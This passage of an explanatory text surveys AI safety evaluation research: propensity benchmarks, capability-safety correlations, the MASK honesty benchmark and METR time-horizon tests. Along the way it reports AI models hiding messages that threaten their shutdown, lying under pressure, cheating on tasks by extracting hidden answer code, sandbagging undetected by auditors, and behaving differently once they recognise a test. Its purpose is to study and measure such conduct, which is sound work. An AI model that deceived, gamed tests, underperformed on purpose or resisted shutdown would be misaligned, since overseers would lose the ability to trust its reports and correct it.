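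Scores also varied with the kind of harm. With the original tool names, models used the harmful tool in 55.5% of cybersecurity tasks on average, but in 34.1% of those involving biological weapons. Claude Sonnet 4's scores ranged from 3.7% for biological weapons to 21.2% for self-proliferation. A single score for a model's propensity hides these differences and would change with the mixture of tasks.

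### Propensity and general capability

Sehwag and colleagues compared the models' propensity scores with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The correlation was about 0.10, so they concluded that general capability is largely unrelated to propensity. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had high ratings, but their propensity scores were 79.0% and 12.2%.

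The direction of even this weak correlation is unclear, because the caption to the paper's graph describes a positive correlation between capability and propensity, while the text describes one between capability and safety, which would be the opposite result. The direction hardly matters when the correlation is this small. The larger problem is that it is based on only 12 models, so a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The benchmark therefore gives good examples of capable models that behave very differently, but it cannot rule out a substantial link between capability and propensity.

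Simulated tools also make harmful acts unrealistically simple, because choosing a ready-made tool requires none of the planning that a real attack does. But a broken safe tool next to a working forbidden one may look like a test, and a model that notices this may behave differently. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that real tools in an isolated environment would be more realistic, at least for cybersecurity.

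The design does not completely remove the effect of ability either. A model usually has to collect information from other tools before it can use the safe tool, whereas the harmful tool requires none. A weak model might choose the harmful tool because it is easier to operate. That could partly explain why, without pressure, Llama 3.1 8B used the harmful tool in 37.6% of runs and the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 11.9%. It is a less plausible explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used the harmful tool about as often as the smaller Llama.

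### Measuring changes instead of levels

Renaming a tool shows how a model's behaviour responds to one change in its situation. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI (2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *Propensity Inference*. They varied 12 features of a situation in 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

Suppose a model sabotages its own shutdown in an experiment. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the experimenters may have found a prompt that would lead it to do almost anything. The rate of sabotage alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. If the model interferes just as often with processes that pose no threat to it, self-preservation becomes a less likely explanation.

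Comparing a model with itself across situations also removes much of the effect of ability. Suppose a threat doubles how often models attempt an action, from 2% to 4% of runs. A model that always succeeds will complete the action in 2% and then 4% of runs, and one that succeeds half the time will complete it in 1% and then 2%, so the rate doubles for both. The comparison fails if the threat also makes the action harder to complete.

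The environments gave models opportunities for *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning acting on their own in ways people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant selects messages for a chief executive to read and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a warning about an AI system copying itself out of the company. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid the word "misaligned" because much of this behaviour could have other explanations.

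The 12 factors fall into two groups. Six are strategic factors, which affect whether unsanctioned behaviour would make sense for a system pursuing a goal. The other six serve as a comparison.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Whether that goal conflicts with what people in the scenario want | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
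| Whether the model faces replacement or another threat | Instructions about how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything | The date |
| Whether its reasoning is said to be private | The label it uses to mark its reasoning |

The researchers set these factors at random and independently, then used *logistic regression* to estimate the effect of each. This method works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

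odds of unsanctioned behaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

Each c is the effect of one factor. The baseline b differs for every combination of model and environment, so it accounts for lasting differences in how able or willing each model is. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5% to about 10%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. In percentage points, the second change would look more than three times as large as the first.

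### What the factors explained

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by how much each improved the regression's fit to the data. Because the groups can overlap in what they explain, a group's improvement can depend on whether it is added first or last, so the researchers averaged the two results for the strategic factors. If the strategic factors improved the fit by 60 units alone, the others by 50 alone, and all twelve by 100, then adding the strategic factors last would improve it by 100 − 50 = 50 units. Their share would be (60 + 50)/2 = 55 units, or 55% of the total.

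In the actual data, the strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the twelve factors explained. For most models, this share was between 30% and 70%, although six of the 23 produced too little evidence for an estimate. This suggests that goals, conflicts and similar considerations influence unsanctioned behaviour. But the share depends on which factors the researchers included and how forcefully they presented them, so it doesn't mean that half of models' unsanctioned behaviour in general is strategic.

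The researchers then sorted the models into four groups by capability, from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku to those such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They found no clear trend across these groups in the share explained by strategic factors.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting up a conflict over that goal, telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it whether to act independently. In 92% of the cases where a goal or a conflict had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. Whether the act would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models responded more to the drama of the situation than to the consequences of acting, although the clues about consequences were often subtle and the models may have missed them.

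More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict. But much of this result came from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the company's stated aims conflicted with the request, recent Claude models often asked the user to confirm instead of sending the email. The researchers classed asking for confirmation as unsanctioned, but a careful human assistant might do the same.

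Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without this environment and three others where the behaviour could be defended on similar grounds. In the two more capable groups, the effect of goal conflict became much smaller and the balance between strategic and non-strategic factors moved towards the non-strategic ones. The rise in sensitivity is therefore a tentative finding, and the high rate of evaluation awareness in the Claude 4.5 models makes it even harder to interpret.

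One of the excluded environments also shows how inability can affect the data. Models had to check records of earlier tests for reward hacking, and many failed to read all the records. Llama 3.3 70B recommended going ahead despite the reward hacking in almost every run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 1%. Part of that gap could reflect how thoroughly the models read rather than how willing they were to hide misconduct.

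Adding irrelevant material causes the same problem, because it can change the task as well as the setting. In the spam filter environment, the fuller version had 16 emails instead of 8, which could make an important warning easier to miss. The extra material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. Without a separate test of whether each model detected the warning, neither result is clear evidence about the models' dispositions.

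### The danger of circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments. They had to keep changing the scenarios until some appeared, as researchers in this field often do. This can lead to *circular analysis*, in which researchers select a situation because it produced a result and then treat that result as evidence about the cause.

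A threat can seem to cause misbehaviour even if the model misbehaves in 2% of runs with or without it. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a threatening scenario and runs each 100 times. There is about a two in three chance that at least one version will produce five or more cases of misbehaviour. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat and runs it another 100 times, it will produce two cases on average. The threat will seem to have more than doubled the misbehaviour, but the first count was high by chance and the second simply returned to normal.

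Rerunning the chosen version with the threat would expose this kind of luck. But it would not help if the researcher had adjusted the wording until that particular threat produced misbehaviour. Almost any change might then reduce the misbehaviour, including one unrelated to self-preservation.

To limit the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so a revision had to increase unsanctioned behaviour across many situations, not just the one they expected to be worst. They also published their main questions and planned analysis in advance. Some risk remained because they did not make every combination equally likely. Goal conflict was present in 75% of samples, for instance, so they had more feedback on how well revisions worked with a conflict than without one. They think the effect on their results was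 small.

These precautions make the comparisons between factors fairer, but the researchers built the environments to provoke rare behaviour, so a factor that matters there may matter less in ordinary use. The factors also can't be compared where the behaviour never occurs. GPT-5 behaved acceptably in every sample from 10 of the 11 environments, so almost all the evidence about which factors affect its behaviour comes from the remaining one.

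A large effect also does not necessarily mean a large danger. Suppose a conflict raises one model's rate of misbehaviour from 0.1% to 1%, and another's from 40% to 50%. The odds rise about tenfold for the first model and by half for the second, yet the second is far more likely to misbehave with or without a conflict. Someone deciding whether to deploy either model would need to know how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, and environments designed to provoke misbehaviour cannot measure that.

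## Whether safety scores rise with general capability

One way to predict how the next, more capable model will behave is to check whether more capable models have behaved better so far. This is the question of statistical separation, which PropensityBench addressed with only 12 models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studied it with 26 chat models and a wide range of safety benchmarks. The researchers were concerned that developers could present capability gains as safety progress, which they call *safetywashing*. If a larger model scores higher on a "safety" benchmark only because it knows more, its developer can advertise the score without having done anything specific for safety.

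### From a table of scores to a correlation

The researchers began with a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component, PC₁, and it gives each model a single capability score:

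capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

For the chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders. If no two models tie, this is

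ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

Here is the calculation for four invented models, with ranks in brackets (1 is the lowest).

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Quiz on common myths | Resisting jailbreaks | Disagreeing with mistaken users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
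| **A** | 40 | 10 | −1.84 (1) | 30 (1) | 55 (2) | 80 (4) |
| **B** | 50 | 20 | −0.76 (2) | 45 (3) | 70 (4) | 60 (2) |
| **C** | 60 | 50 | 1.21 (3) | 40 (2) | 50 (1) | 70 (3) |
| **D** | 70 | 40 | 1.40 (4) | 60 (4) | 60 (3) | 50 (1) |
| **Correlation with capability** | | | | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

When there are only two capability benchmarks and they rise together, PC₁ weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge and 1.26 below it in maths, so its capability score is −1.84. On the myths quiz, models B and C are each one place away from their capability rank, so Σd² is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

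Four models are far too few for a real study, because two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. Even with 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily be chance.

### High, low and negative correlations

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. They report results as percentages, so the 0.787 for MT-Bench below appears in the paper as 78.7%. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

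| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **QuALITY** | Answering questions about long texts | 0.888 |
| **ETHICS** | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| **MT-Bench** | Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly | 0.787 |
| **Chatbot Arena** | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.621 |
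| **Discrim-Eval** | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
| **CrowS-Pairs** | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| **Human jailbreaks** | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.314 |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| **Sycophancy** | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| **WMDP, biosecurity** | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.875 |

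QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) are common tests of alignment with human preferences. Their high correlations with general capability are unsurprising because people tend to prefer answers that are correct and well explained.

The correlations show that these two benchmarks do not isolate alignment, but Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these results that many of the distinctions people draw between alignment and capability are "distinctions without a difference". Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than it was able to write, and larger models' performance on MT-Bench does not change that.

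ETHICS and Sycophancy both concern morality, yet their correlations with general capability have opposite signs. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while Sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI test how models tend to behave. They warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation. Their results for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, support the warning. The correlation was −0.373 for its ambiguous questions and 0.768 for its unambiguous ones, so the unambiguous questions are mostly a reading test. Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported results on them as a safety measure.

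They also count negative correlations as low. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent safetywashing, because a developer cannot raise such a score just by building a larger model. But a correlation of −0.668 is as far from statistical independence as one of 0.668. The result for WMDP follows almost directly from its design, since it is a knowledge test scored in reverse.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, also rewards being right. For a model that always states the same confidence,

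Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but claims only 70% confidence scores 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, which is better even though its confidence is wrong and the other model's is exactly right. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU. When Ren and colleagues measured only the calibration error, which corresponds to the first term, the correlation fell to 0.201.

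### Results on newer models

All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability as the average of MMLU and GPQA scores, after putting both on the same scale.

More capable models did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers added newer models, for a total of about 40, the correlation for avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and the one for resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so the results do not show that the relationship changed between generations.

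The jailbreak result differs from those of 2024, when all three jailbreak benchmarks in *Safetywashing* correlated negatively with capability. Both the tests and the models were different, so it is unclear why. But it would be a mistake to assume that the negative correlations from 2024 are permanent.

Correlations from small groups of models are especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off, in which models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in other agents' records tended to refuse or fail to carry out harmful tasks less often. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

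The harmful-task benchmark, AgentHarm, also counts a failed attempt as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, which had one of the lowest scores on GPQA. It may have failed at tasks it was willing to do, which is also the problem with AISI's count of completed attacks. Some of the safety score's correlation with capability may therefore come from how the score is calculated.

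### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

TruthfulQA, whose scores have a correlation of 0.812 with general capability, illustrates a common confusion between accuracy and honesty. A model can give a false answer because it believes something false or because it asserts something it does not believe, and only the second is dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that scores accuracy and honesty separately.

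A model is inaccurate if its belief about a proposition is false. It lies if, under pressure, it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends that statement to convince someone. The benchmark does not measure intent, but in each of its 1,500 situations, such as writing a press release or a grant proposal, a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody.

"Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else. The researchers ask a direct question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they also ask two related questions. They record no belief if the answers conflict. Another language model classifies each reply by which version of the proposition it supports.

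One of the benchmark's propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The true figure was 11.4%. Suppose the pressure prompt makes the model a politician's press assistant and asks for a statement celebrating the near-disappearance of poverty. The possible results include:

| Answer to neutral questions | Statement in the press release | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
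| Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Avoids giving a figure | Evasive | Accurate |
| Changes from one question to the next | Below 5% | No belief, so not a lie | No belief |

An ordinary fact-checker would reject the press releases in the second and third rows for the same reason. In the fourth row, the model lies by asserting something it believes is false, although the claim happens to be true.

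Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing used in training (rank correlation 0.873), but honesty scores fell (−0.599). The honesty score is the percentage of situations in which the model did not lie.

The score has a weakness, however. A model with no belief cannot lie, so ignorance improves its score. Some of the paper's results show how much this matters:

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lies | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score |
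|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% |
| **GPT-4o** | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% |
| **Grok 2** | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score of all 32 models in the paper's full results, but it gave an honest answer in only 13.9% of situations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave honest answers more than three times as often.

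Ren and colleagues checked for this problem by removing the situations in which a model had no belief. The negative correlation weakened but remained. It disappeared on a stricter version of the score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

In the published figures for all 32 models, the percentage of honest answers has almost no correlation with accuracy (about 0.10). But if we count only the situations in which a model either lied or answered honestly, the honest share falls as accuracy rises (a correlation of about −0.49). More knowledgeable models are honest about as often as the others, but they lie more often, in situations where weaker models are evasive or have no belief. This supports the view that knowledge did not make models more honest. It is weaker evidence that knowledge made them less honest, because we can't know what the weaker models would have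 done if they had known the facts.

Better instruction-following might also explain part of the result. In most of the benchmark's categories, 15 to 25% of the prompts directly ask the model to take a position that contradicts its beliefs, and in the disinformation category about half do. A user who requests disinformation is misusing the model, and a model that complies is behaving as intended unless its developer wanted it to refuse.

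Some evidence suggests that models can recognise these statements as false. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statement, its answer matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases.

### Later honesty scores

Scale AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark, maintains a leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, based on 500 unpublished situations. Honesty scores on it range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 95.3% when it reasoned before answering, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.9% and DeepSeek's R1 57.3%. All three were among the more capable models of their time, so high capability does not prevent a high honesty score.

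Model size does not determine the score within one company either. Claude Opus 4, which is larger than Sonnet 4, scored 87.9%. Reasoning before answering raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3% to 82.1%, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored slightly lower at its highest reasoning setting (46.8%) than at its lowest (49.7%).

The top score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard was already 96.1% in the September 2025 version and has barely moved since. A test this close to its maximum can't distinguish well between the best models. The leaderboard also omits accuracy and training compute, so it doesn't show whether the correlation of −0.599 still holds for 2026 models.

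### What a correlation across models can show

Ren and colleagues attribute the higher honesty scores mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning. If developers who work harder on safety also tend to build larger models, or smaller ones, the correlation will mix the effects of safety work and capability.

Suppose one developer does little honesty training, and its small, medium and large models score 50, 45 and 40 for honesty. Another does a lot, and its small, medium and large models score 70, 65 and 60. All three of the second developer's models are more capable than any of the first's. Within each developer's models, honesty falls as capability rises, but across all six the rank correlation between capability and honesty is 0.54. Either developer would be wrong to infer from that correlation that its next, larger model will be more honest.

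The same thing can happen inside one company, because a developer is likely to put more effort into the safety of its main product than into that of a small experimental model. Capability could then make behaviour worse while safety work makes it better, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving a correlation of zero.

In their larger group of models, Wang and colleagues measured how capability correlated with safety among models from the same developer. The correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Safety still differed considerably between developers after the researchers adjusted for capability. This is consistent with training choices affecting safety, but each developer contributed only a few models, and the researchers did not measure how much safety training the models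 had received.

Models from the same family are also not independent evidence. Eight of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* were versions of Qwen 1.5, probably trained on similar data by similar methods. The models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. Over such a wide range, capability can explain much of the variation in a score even if it explains very little of the difference between two leading models.

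A low correlation with capability does not show that a safety benchmark is good, since scores assigned by coin toss would have an expected correlation of zero. One check is whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) analysed 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but those for the same safety concept did not. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared the benchmarks that *Safetywashing* had found to be distinct from capability. Many had very low correlations with one another, though the three jailbreak benchmarks agreed clearly.

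Disagreement between the benchmarks means that the part of a safety score not explained by capability doesn't measure a single general quality called "safety". It doesn't prove that the benchmarks are mostly noise, since social bias, flattery and resistance to jailbreaks may be different traits.

A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. An AI system that advises doctors on doses will probably make fewer mistakes as it becomes more capable, but a hospital using it today still needs those mistakes to be rare. Rank correlation also ignores the size of differences. If the weakest model resists 10% of attacks, the strongest resists 20% and the rest fall between them in order of capability, the correlation is 1 even though every model is unsafe.

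### Defining safety research by low correlation

Ren and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report their correlations with general capability. They also propose defining AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

The main argument for this is that safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that will remain or get worse as models become more capable, such as sycophancy. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve capability, so safety properties that improve as a by-product need less of researchers' attention. A clear numerical test would also make it harder for a company to present an ordinary upgrade as a safety achievement.

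A less drastic remedy is to compare safety methods on the same model, so that capability stays roughly constant. A method that lowers a model's Brier score without changing its accuracy has improved its calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this but think researchers will not keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite image recognition, where early work on robustness to damaged images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability, as calibration error is. MASK is a later attempt to do this for honesty, although its score still depends on what a model knows.

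The objection to the definition is that it uses a fact about existing models to judge research meant to change models. A method may improve honesty at a fixed level of capability even if honesty also rises with capability across models. For instance, in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) raised one model's honesty on MASK from 20.8% to 38.0% without retraining it. That result would be useful whatever the correlation between honesty and capability across models.

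How the definition classifies research also depends on when the correlation is measured. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse than smaller ones because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. The trend later reversed as models grew larger still. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking correlations regularly for this reason, but their definition would still have classified work on the same 817 questions as safety research in the early years and as capability research a few years later.

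## Capability tests that depend on how the model behaves

Comparing safety scores with capability scores assumes that the capability scores are accurate. But a capability test only records what a model did. To infer what the model can do, testers have to assume that it was trying to do the task they set. Everitt and colleagues showed with their block towers that models often don't make full use of their abilities. A model may also cheat, or do badly on purpose.

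METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same test runs gave a result of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

### What a time horizon is

These figures are *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. When the model succeeds, it usually works several times faster than the expert.

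The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. The version used to test Sol has 228 tasks (METR, 2026), and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more.

METR first tries out tools and settings on a separate small set of tasks, to bring out the model's best performance. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the same form as the one for ability in item response theory:

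P(success) = S(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. Because the formula uses logarithms, the model's chance of success depends on the ratio of t to h. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 8 hours has a 65% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

A time horizon averages over very different tasks. Among those that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

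### Three ways to count a cheating run

In its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
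|---|---|---|
| **As failures (its usual rule)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Not at all (runs discarded)** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As successes** | More than 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows how the results can differ so much. Suppose a model makes 60 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 20, fails honestly in 16 and cheats in 24. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure (20 out of 60), 56% if we discard the attempts where it cheated (20 out of 36) and 73% if cheating counts as success (44 out of 60). With a slope of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 7, 21 and 51 hours. Because the curve is fairly flat, a moderate change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon.

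For Sol, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so the counting method makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate rules out very little. The figure of 270 hours is far beyond the range of task lengths, and METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

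Part of the uncertainty would remain even if models never cheated. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its ability ends. The Decoder reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a similar range of 8.5 to 55 hours.

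Harder tasks would narrow these intervals, but METR would still have to decide how to count a cheating run, which depends on what it wants to measure.

### Which figure measures capability

The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three for someone who wants to know how often Sol will do a job properly, but it treats cheating as inability. Under the Codex criterion, a model that cheats may still have been able to do what the user wanted, and Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had kept trying.

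If cheating counts as success, a test measures the ability to get a passing score by any means. Finding a hole in a test is a skill that matters for security, but task length is the wrong scale for it, because copying an answer out of hidden code may be no harder when the task would take a person 100 hours than when it would take one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* correctly converts 270 hours into nearly seven working weeks, but that figure is not evidence that Sol can do seven weeks of software development.

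Discarding the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others had it not cheated. But a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly. If only 4 of the 24 cheating runs in the invented example would have succeeded honestly, the model's real success rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%, whereas discarding those runs would give 56%.

The lowest and highest figures are best read as limits on Sol's ability to solve the tasks honestly, because each cheating run would have either succeeded or failed without the cheating. Even the lower limit could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. The obvious way to narrow the range is to close the loopholes, state the rules more plainly and run the tasks again. METR believes prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, and adding a single sentence greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks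 on outsiders.

METR instead judged from the long-term trend, and from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol is below even the lower "High" threshold in that area.

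That conclusion is plausible, but a trend is weak evidence about a model that might have departed from it. OpenAI, whose model was being tested, provided the benchmark scores and had to approve the published evaluation, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR has since widened its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure. The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Such a task has no automatic scorer to exploit, but a poor design could reflect either bad judgement or little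 effort, so the result still depends partly on how the model approached the task.

### Doing badly on purpose

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might have a reason to do it if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, retrain it or delay its release. A sandbagging model does worse because of the consequences it expects from the result, unlike Gemini 1.5 Pro, which measured each block only once out of carelessness. Tests for dangerous capabilities are especially vulnerable to sandbagging because a developer can use a low score to argue that a model is safe.

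METR looked for signs of sandbagging in GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, although the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR's progress report of February 2026 describes later experiments in which one model reviewed another's actions and flagged signs that it was pursuing a second task alongside the one METR had set. The reviewer's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

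*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that researchers led by AISI ran to test how well auditors can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify which ones by studying the models' answers, examining their internal activity or training them further, but could not reliably distinguish them from the ordinary models.

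The auditors had more success in recovering the hidden ability. Changing the prompt did not work reliably, but further training consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. Training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score afterwards showed that the first score had been too low, but not that the model had held back on purpose.

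A developer who only needs to know what a model can do may therefore be able to measure the ability without knowing why the model failed to show it. But this evidence comes from models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that came to do so for its own reasons might respond differently to further training.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot recover

Fine-tuning on demonstrations works best when the testers have correct solutions to show the model. They can write these for a school mathematics problem, but not for a research problem that nobody has solved. For tasks that would take an expert several months, even a few demonstrations would be expensive.

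If there are no demonstrations, the testers can reward the model whenever it succeeds. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds during training. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The scoring must also be sound. If the testers trained Sol with the same flawed scorers that it had learned to exploit, it might get better at cheating instead of programming.

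Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model could already do, because it can teach the model something new. Chen and colleagues therefore allowed only small amounts of training when they tested whether a model already had an ability. A developer who wants to show that a model is not dangerous can train it more. If the model still cannot do the dangerous task after thorough training on it, an attacker with fewer resources probably cannot get it to do so either. Any skill the training adds makes this test more cautious.

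The result is still an estimate of the upper limit of the model's ability, because someone may later find a better training method or better tools. A success is much firmer evidence, because a model that breaks into a well-isolated test network without cheating must have been able to do so, whatever its motives.

### Recognising a test is an ability

Tests of behaviour also depend on capability. A model has to notice details such as implausible names, missing records or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave in order to recognise a test. A more capable model is likely to be better at this, and if it recognises the test, it may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

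Models can come to recognise tests more often without anyone training them directly to do so. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that this awareness led models to take fewer covert actions.

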